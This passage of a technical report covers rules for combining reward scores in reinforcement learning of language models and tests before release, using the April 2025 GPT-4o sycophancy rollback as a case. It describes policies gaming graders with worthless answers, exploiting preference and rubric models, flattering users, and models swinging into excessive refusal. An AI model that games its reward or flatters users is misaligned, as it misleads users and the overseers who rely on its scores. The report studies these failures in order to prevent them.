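*GDPO*, from researchers at Nvidia, supports separate normalisation for a different reason. It argues that GRPO discards information by adding the scores before normalising them. Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and two answers per prompt, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which makes them smaller than the formula used elsewhere in this report would.) An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no stronger an update than one that earns a single reward. Separate normalisation gives ±0.71 when the answers differ on one reward and ±1.41 when one answer wins on both.

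Dropping the division by the standard deviation also separates these cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but separate normalisation produces many more distinct values as the number of answers or rewards grows. It still doesn't resolve every tie. The paper gives an example where two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, and presents it as a case where separate normalisation produces non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, each answer's two normalised scores are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero. More distinct values are useful only if they reflect differences that matter, so the training results are better evidence than the number of distinct values.

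The first experiment trained small models to call software tools, with five runs per method. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model called the right tools with the right parameters. The other was 1 for the correct output format and 0 otherwise. The table gives average accuracy and the share of outputs in the correct format on a tool-calling benchmark.

| Training | 1.5B model: accuracy / format | 3B model: accuracy / format |
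|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% / 4.7% | 31.9% / 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% / 76.3% | 39.2% / 81.6% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% / 0% | not tested |
| GDPO | 32.8% / 80.7% | 40.9% / 82.2% |

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the smaller model's correctness reward rose about as high as with GDPO, but the model never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward varies over a range six times as wide as the format reward. When a group's answers differ only in format, ordinary GRPO gives a full-sized update, but without the division the update stays small. This amplification is probably why the model learned the format with ordinary GRPO, though it also makes a preference score dangerous in saturated groups.

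GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest and doesn't always replicate. He et al. repeated the comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. The 1.5B model scored 33.8% with GDPO and 32.6% with GRPO, but the 3B model scored slightly lower with GDPO (35.6%) than with GRPO (36.3%).

Normalising scores separately can also dilute the most important one. With five independent scores of equal weight, correctness has only 20% of the influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, describes four failed attempts at this kind of normalisation, starting with a plain version that used five scores. It cites dilution of the correctness signal as the cause and recommends gating every auxiliary score behind correctness. The evidence for gating is weak, because one of the four failed attempts used gated scores, though it also ran out of memory. None of the four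 beat the project's earlier method, which gated the auxiliary scores and combined them into one number before normalising.

### Cutting the weight compared with adding a gate

The second experiment in *GDPO* tested whether lowering the weight on an easy reward makes a policy optimize for it less. *GDPO* trained models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens.

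With equal weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On AIME, all three models tested ended less accurate than they started, though GDPO's separate normalisation made the drop smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

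The researchers then lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens. Before training, these figures were 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
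| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without a gate, halving the length reward's weight raised the share of overlong answers only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers exceeded the limit. The policy could earn the length reward by stopping earlier, so a smaller incentive was still enough.

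Adding the gate at full weight had a far larger effect than any reduction in weight. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit. The 4.6-point gain is only about one and a half of the benchmark's 30 problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. Short wrong answers no longer received any reward, so the policy had less incentive to stop early on hard problems.

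*GDPO* also reports that weights work more predictably once the gate is in place. This is clearly true of GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rose steadily from 29% to 51% as the weight fell. But with GDPO, the share jumped from 12% to 32% at the first reduction and then hardly changed.

A third experiment used rewards for passing tests and for short correct solutions, and added a reward for code that runs without errors. On one set of programming contest problems, the added reward cut GDPO's rate of faulty programs from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate stayed almost the same. Adding a score therefore doesn't have to worsen results on the main one, particularly if code has to run without errors to pass the tests anyway.

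### What carries over to preference scores

All these auxiliary rewards were for mechanical properties such as format and length, which a program can measure exactly, and the rewards have a maximum. Once nearly every answer is short enough, the length reward hardly varies and stops changing the policy. A preference score can keep rising as the policy finds new ways to exploit it, so the percentages above don't predict the effect of adding one.

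The arithmetic carries over because the formulas don't depend on what a score measures. The finding that a policy maximises an easy reward over a wide range of weights probably carries over too, since Li and colleagues saw the same with a faulty grader. A gate would stop the policy from earning preference scores with wrong answers, but it wouldn't remove the preference model's biases in scoring correct answers.

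*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on scores from model graders. It trains models to describe images, using language models to grade the accuracy, completeness and writing of each description. Ye and colleagues prove that GRPO's loss of information also affects continuous scores, because any two combinations with the same total get the same advantage. They report better results with separate normalisation than with GRPO. They also used a gate that counted the writing score only if the description's length was within a set range relative to a reference description.

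The 3-billion-parameter model improved on benchmarks of accuracy and completeness (from 43.3 to 50.8), usefulness for answering questions (from 70.0 to 75.0), and overall preference (from −34.0 to −3.8). CapRL, an earlier model with the same base, scored higher on usefulness (82.6), but its descriptions were about three times as long as the base model's, and its preference score fell to −50.6. These scores are closer to a general preference score than format or length is, but they still came from separate, defined criteria.

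### Confining the preference score to a band

The main evidence that combining a verifier with a preference model can beat using either alone comes from Tao and colleagues. They combined the two because verifiers give no signal in saturated groups and reject many correct answers. In a sample of answers to problems that are hard to check, one rule-based verifier recognised 68.4% of the correct answers and another only 38.6%. AceMath-7B-RM, a preference model for mathematics, could recognise 91.7%, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

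Two models were trained on three sets of 2,000 problems, one set per run. The first set had answers that a program could check easily, the second had answers in forms that often mislead a verifier, and the third mixed the two kinds. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell shows two averages: accuracy on four easily checked benchmarks, then accuracy on two that are hard to check, where GPT-4o compared the answers with reference solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

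| Training problems | Preference model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. It also led all six for an 8-billion-parameter model, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter preference model with a 72-billion-parameter one gave about the same results, so the gains did not depend on a large grader.

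A plain weighted sum of the same two scores did little better than the verifier alone. The best of three weightings reached 58.7 on the easily checked benchmarks and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the harder ones to check. The verifier alone reached 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO reached 62.0 and 73.2. These results don't prove that the band is better than other ways of controlling the preference score. AceMath's scores can differ by many points, so they may have outweighed the verifier even at a nominal weight of 0.1. Tao and colleagues didn't report a comparison with separate normalisation or a gate.

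Most of HERO's benefit seems to have come from ranking wrong answers. When only failing answers had varied scores, accuracy was 61.4 on the easily checked benchmarks and 68.4 on the harder one, compared with 59.4 and 62.2 when, apparently, only passing answers had varied scores. A gate would remove this benefit because it treats all failing answers alike.

This result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which a small bonus pushed the policy in the wrong direction when all the answers were wrong. The results probably differ because the extra scores measured different things. Li and colleagues' bonus rewarded brevity, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is close to a solution, whereas AceMath was trained on mathematical answers whose correctness a program could check. In mixed groups, AceMath usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones, although in about 14%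 of groups it did little better than chance. It could also give credit to correct answers that the verifier had rejected. A preference model trained on general helpfulness might offer neither benefit.

Even a specialised preference model was unreliable as the only reward. When Tao and colleagues trained on AceMath's score alone, using problems that were hard to check, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The preference-only results in the table presumably come from checkpoints before such a collapse. Training remained stable on easily checked problems.

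A band half-width of 0.05 worked best on easily checked tasks, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on mixed tasks because the verifier made more mistakes there. These widths matter only in groups with both passing and failing answers.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the preference scores vary widely:

prompt weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k × (σ_p − average σ_p)))

Here σ_p is the spread of the preference scores for the prompt, and k sets how sharply the weight rises. The paper gives the limits as 0.5 and 2.0 in one place and 0.4 and 3.0 in another. Adding this step raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easily checked benchmarks and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math.

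It is unclear why this step helped. The formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, which cancels if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Tao and colleagues call the step a reweighting of advantages, and a weight applied to the advantages would not cancel, so a developer copying the method should apply it there. A wide spread can also reflect uncertainty in the preference model's scores rather than an informative prompt.

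### When no amount of quality should excuse a violation

When scores are added together, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, which is a serious problem if one of the measures is safety. Suppose four answers each have three performance scores and one safety score, with each measure normalised separately across the four answers and weighted equally. Only one answer is unsafe, so its normalised safety score is −1.73. If it also ranks first on all three performance measures, and the scores on each are evenly spaced, each adds +1.34. Its total is +2.29, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely.

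A much larger weight on safety can prevent this if every other score has a fixed limit. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such a weight to train a model that answers questions about images, in a weighted sum that also penalises needless refusals. When safety and the refusal penalty had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. A large weight offers less protection against a score with no upper limit, such as the output of many preference models. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects to penalties in general because a high enough reward can always outweigh them.

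A veto removes the trade-off by cancelling the reward for any answer that breaks a rule. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and by 0 otherwise. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to questions about images. A listed error, such as a common hallucination, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric.

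*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also points out faults in multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. A violation raises a negative reward to zero, and a second violation adds no further penalty. The paper instead proposes estimating reward and violations separately, selecting the actions with the fewest expected violations, and using reward only to choose among those actions.

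Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with negative rewards by applying the veto after normalisation. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with simulated dementia patients. A separate judge marks each conversation as safe (c = 0) or unsafe (c = 1):

advantage = performance advantage if c = 0

advantage = −λ if c = 1

If every conversation in a group is unsafe, this rule makes all of them less likely, whereas multiplying their rewards by zero would make the rewards equal and give GRPO no differences to learn from. Song and colleagues state that an unsafe conversation always ranks below every safe one. This is guaranteed only if λ exceeds 5, because their performance advantage adds five scores that can each go as low as −1.

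Adding only the veto to GDPO cut the share of conversations with a serious safety violation from 7.6% to 2.8%. The average score for quality of care fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, as the policy became more cautious. The complete method also changed the normalisation and rewarded each turn that reduced the patient's distress or resistance. It scored 0.82 for quality of care, with a violation rate of 2.1%. The veto therefore accounts for most of the gain in safety, and the other changes more than reversed the drop in quality of care.

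A developer can also use a veto against known ways of exploiting a preference model. Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on about 5 million human votes, but image generators learned to exploit it with unrequested garbled text and excessive realism. They added detectors for these faults and changed the normalised preference score as follows:

if a detector finds a fault: preference score = the lower of 0 and the original score

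If a detector finds a fault, an image with a score of +1.3 drops to 0, while one with −0.4 stays at −0.4. Images without the fault get no bonus, so the policy can't raise its reward just by avoiding it. The detectors apply only where the fault matters. For example, realism doesn't count as a fault when the user asked for a photograph.

With this design and equal weights on all three scores, an open image model gained 69 points on a public leaderboard where users vote between unlabelled images. A stronger model gained 20, with a margin of error of 13 on its final score. Ban and colleagues report that a plain weighted average worked less well. The detectors catch only faults the developers have already noticed, and a false alarm lowers a good image's reward.

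### Changing the weights during training

Developers can also change the weights during training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) normalises its rewards separately and gradually raises the weight of its knowledge-graph reward. Weng and colleagues instead faded out their general score. With ordinary GRPO, fading out a score has almost no effect in saturated groups. Leaving the score out of some training steps entirely, as DeepSeek did for R1, works in every group.

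The rule from He and colleagues that favours whichever score varies most relative to its average makes such changes automatically. Each score's weight is its share of the total coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean:

weight of score i = CV_i / (CV_1 + CV_2 + … + CV_K)

With GRPO, this raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 36.3% to 36.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model. A language model also graded summaries for quality and conciseness, and the total score out of 20 rose from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The method added less than 3% to training time, while an alternative that compared gradients added about 160% to 190%.

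Weighting by the coefficient of variation is a poor fit for preference scores, because the coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the mean depends on where zero is. If a verifier passes half the answers and the preference scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, the preference score gets 31% of the weight. Adding 10 to every preference score leaves all comparisons between answers unchanged but cuts that weight to 2%. If the preference scores stay as they were and the pass rate rises to 95%, the weight rises to 66%. He et al. acknowledge the problem with shifted scores and suggest subtracting the lowest score in each batch when a reward model has no known limits.

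### Which rule suits which situation

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The scores have fixed limits and similar, known spreads | Weighted sum, discarding groups that the verifier can't separate | The weight cancels in any saturated group that remains |
| Several useful scores have different scales, and none is nearly mastered | Separate normalisation, with weights applied afterwards | It magnifies small differences and can dilute correctness |
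| The extra score rewards something easy, such as brevity | Gate, preferably with separate normalisation | The policy learns nothing when every answer fails |
| The verifier rejects many correct answers, and the preference model is good at recognising them | Band | The preference model decides the whole comparison in saturated groups |
| No level of quality should excuse a violation | Veto applied to the advantage | The policy may become too cautious |
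| The policy exploits a known fault in the preference model | Veto that removes only positive preference scores | New exploits go undetected |

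## Testing a new or reweighted score before release

After choosing a rule for combining scores, a developer still has to test how a new score affects the finished model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that included a new reward score among other changes. The updated model had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, but it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

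### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April update to ChatGPT combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data, among others. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

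Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality. It also did well in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and the company measured their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible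 for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on users' reactions.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

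### How much the thumbs signal explains

OpenAI has not published the weight of the new signal or the spread of either its score or the primary score, so nobody outside the company can calculate the signal's influence share. It also has not published how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score, or an ablation comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the signal. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part".

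Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Their report supports the view that user feedback was to blame, but it is a second-hand account of an internal finding and includes no figures.

The same investigation gives a reason to doubt that the new signal was the only cause. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. If OpenAI trained the March version without the thumbs signal, something else had already made it flattering. OpenAI also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The signal probably contributed, but we can't tell from the public evidence how much, or whether its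 weight was small.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that the sycophancy arose because one score was easier for the policy to raise than the others. That score probably came from a reward model that OpenAI trained to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks for an opinion on their own business plan has a stake in the answer that a hired rater would not have.

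### Criticism and promised changes

Critics objected to the decision to launch as much as to the training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that those testers should be able to block a launch until someone has explained what feels wrong. He also wants a test for every behaviour that OpenAI's published model guidelines call for or forbid. Those guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI launched the update without testing for it.

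OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to its release process. It planned to let some users try updates early and to explain each update's known limitations when announcing it.

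Most of these changes concern the release process. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy but asks what such tests would have shown. A single sycophancy result would have been hard to interpret without a comparison showing which change had raised it.

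### Log each score and its influence share

The first check needs no extra training run. For every group of answers, the developer records each score before and after weighting, its standard deviation, and its correlation with the advantage. These figures, broken down by environment along with the share of saturated groups, show where a new score determines how the answers compare. The developer has to keep recording them throughout the training run.

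Such a log can show the kind of weakening that OpenAI describes. Suppose the primary score has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and each of three new scores has a weighted standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are independent, adding one new score reduces the primary score's influence share to 80%, and adding all three reduces it to 57%.

An influence share doesn't show which behaviour a score rewards. To find a likely exploit before training, a developer can use a measure called exposure, which Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, calculate for each known flaw in a grader:

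exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the grader accepts

Suppose a training step has 256 answers. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and that the grader misses 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.5% of them and that the grader misses 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy should therefore learn the first flaw sooner, even though the grader catches it more often.

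Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 GRPO runs, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with seven different model graders. The flaws were worthless answers that some graders accepted, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the grader accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so got a large advantage.

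The untrained model almost never produced these flaws, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, another flaw that the grader accepted more often later became dominant. A preference score has no accept or reject decision, so a developer would have to replace the acceptance rate with how much a trait raises the score, which Lyu and colleagues did not test. Flattery is far more common in ordinary answers than a lone bracket, so a policy would have many chances to learn that flattery raises the score.

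### Train with and without the new score

The most direct test is to train two models from the same starting point, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, using the new score for only one. Repeating both runs with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. The developer should also test several weights, because lowering a weight may barely change behaviour, as in GDPO's experiments with a length reward. The comparison must also include tasks that the new score never grades, since DeepSeek saw programming performance fall as its helpfulness reward rose.

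*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for a score much like OpenAI's. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and about 0.1% of answers get one. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as a third reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, setting the weight on the heart score to 0, 0.1 and 0.3 while keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

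The helpfulness score fell further when hearts had more weight. The safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights, perhaps because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. The model's tone became bubblier, and when training over-optimized the heart score, the model ended its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Each score was used on a separate set of prompts, so no answer was graded for both hearts and helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest that training on hearts left less room for improving the other two scores.

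A preference score with a weight of only 0.1 can also have different effects on different models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two models to give long factual answers, using these rewards:

without preference: reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.5 × coverage

with preference: reward = 0.5 × grounding + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × preference

Grounding is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. Coverage is a rubric score for including the important points. Preference is 1 if a judging model ranks the answer above one from the untrained model. If the three scores were independent and had equal spreads, the preference score's influence share would be about 2%. The table gives the results without the preference score and then with it.

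| Measure | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded answers | 25.8% → 27.3% | 49.9% → 38.2% |
| Coverage of important points | 0.480 → 0.499 | 0.457 → 0.461 |
| Creative writing, win rate against a fixed model | 18.0% → 29.2% | 2.8% → 5.8% |

Adding the preference score improved every measure for the Qwen model but lowered grounding by almost 12 percentage points for the Llama-based model. A developer who tested only the Qwen model would have missed this drop. The weight on coverage also fell from 0.5 to 0.4 at the same time, which may account for some of the differences.

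A third run could show whether a change in behaviour comes from the new score's bias or from the weakening of the primary reward. The developer replaces the new score with random numbers that have the same spread, as Gwak and Ritter did for a different purpose. Random numbers dilute the primary reward just as much but don't favour any trait. If flattery rises only with the real score, the score's bias is responsible. If it rises about as much with the random numbers, weakening the primary reward was enough to cause it. OpenAI's account includes both explanations, and this kind of run could show how much each contributed.

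### Test the changes in combination

Several changes can each pass a test alone and still fail together, even if their effects simply add. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.5 less than a plain one, and each of three new scores gives it 0.2 more. With one new score, the flattering answer's total reward is still 0.3 lower, but with all three it is 0.1 higher, so training makes flattery more common.

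Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. A developer can use fewer runs by training one model with no changes, one with all of them, and one for each change, with only that change left out. That takes five runs for three changes and twelve for ten. In the example, the developer would learn that leaving out any one of the three scores is enough to put the flattering answer 0.1 behind again.

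OpenAI did evaluate its combined model before launch, so testing the combination is only useful if a test measures the behaviour that goes wrong. The tests also have to cover features that were not part of training, such as memory. A model that seems balanced in a fresh conversation may flatter more when it can draw on a user's history, and a test with memory switched off would not detect this.

### Score samples with graders that training did not use

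A rising reward shows only that the policy is scoring higher with the grader used to train it. To find out whether the answers have improved, the developer needs a held-out grader, one that was not used in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues have tested this approach in the most detail for rubric graders.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in each domain. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers to separate test prompts throughout training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both domains.

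Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training grader had started to credit since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. A rate of 65% means about two thirds of the policy's apparent new progress was false by the panel's standards. The researchers also asked judges to rate the answers' overall quality without seeing the rubric.

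| Training run | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality (1–7 scale) | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 39% → 65% | −2.26 | 4.1 times |
| Medical, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 | 2.8 times |
| Science, weak grader | 63% → 75% | −1.65 | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 | 1.6 times |

With the weak grader, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, which used a separate grader, the medical model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started with an exploitation rate near 39% under the weak grader, and the rate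 rose by about 25 points.

A stronger grader reduced the exploitation but did not end it, and overall quality fell even in the best run, partly because the rubrics emphasized what to include. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. A developer who checked the model with a grader not used in training but kept the same rubric would have missed this decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific faults or changing the weights, but tested neither.

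Stopping earlier would have limited the damage from the weak grader, but its own reward never showed when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or very near it. Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, let it write answers, and compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

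gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with the rubric

The gap is usually negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that follow the rubric unprompted. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap can therefore suggest when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because its target is answers that follow the rubric.

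The panel was about as accurate as the strong training grader. Measured against the judgments of medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. The panel was useful mainly because the policy had never trained against it. But OpenAI made one of the panel's members and both training graders, so these models may share some errors. If so, the true exploitation rates are higher than measured, because a criterion counted as exploited only when all three panel members rejected it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

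A held-out grader can also confirm that an improvement is real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a language model's scores to improve an agent's instructions rather than its parameters, then had a judge from another company's model family score the results again. The gain was 0.069 with the original judge and 0.129 with the second, although the comparison covered only 12 tasks.

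A preference score can be checked against a second preference model trained on different people's comparisons, because a different network trained on the same feedback would probably reward flattery in the same way.

### Delete the evidence and grade again

Some grading errors are easy to expose without a panel. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied what they call vacuous credit, in which a grader marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gives it full credit.

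The test for this problem used 1,000 training answers that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion and left the general remarks in place. As a control, it also made versions that kept the required content but not the general remarks. The table shows how often the grader still gave credit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | General remarks deleted |
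|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

An accurate grader's figure in the first column would be near zero. Both graders usually gave credit for content that had been deleted, though this result depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted all of it. The newer grader was better but still failed on more than two thirds of the answers.

Vacuous credit, like a verifier's mistakes, can reverse the direction of an update. When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model with either grader, the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell.

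Their remedy is to grade each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts:

criterion score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 therefore earns 0.1, its lowest score. The full method also revises the rubrics during training and checks whether a small model can use the answer to pass a quiz that requires the relevant facts. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO. Other variants of GRPO came much closer, within 0.2 points in one case. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points on a hard set of medical conversations and by 2.6 on questions about dental X-rays. Each result comes from one training run,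 so the case for the remedy is weaker than the case for the deletion test.

### Test for the new score's known bias

General benchmarks may not measure the behaviour that a new score encourages, so the developer also needs tests aimed at the score's likely bias. For a score based on user approval, the test prompts can present a bad business plan, a false belief stated with confidence, or a user's anger at a friend. As an example of the first, the updated GPT-4o told someone who asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential".

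A useful version of this test presents the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model rates the plan higher when it is presented as the user's, the difference measures flattery, and nobody has to judge the plan's quality. Developers should run the test on models trained with and without the new score. Comparing the results would show how much flattery the score added, which would answer Adler's question more directly than a single result.

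Tests need long conversations as well as short prompts, because some behaviour develops over a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, through both the chat interface and the API. When the researchers retested the API two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A result therefore applies only to the version and setting tested, and a developer has to repeat the tests after every update.

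The developer should also decide before testing how large an increase would stop the release, because a limit set in advance is harder to dismiss. OpenAI went ahead with a release despite expert testers' doubts because the results from users were good.

### Why an A/B test on user approval misses the problem

An A/B test can miss flaws in a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though it uses real people. OpenAI's A/B tests measure those ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product, which is much the same thing as the reward measures. A policy that has learned to win approval through flattery will also get more approval in the test, and will look more successful the better it exploits the reward.

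If approval rises from 60% to 66%, testing more users can confirm that the rise is real, but it can't show whether users liked better advice or more praise.

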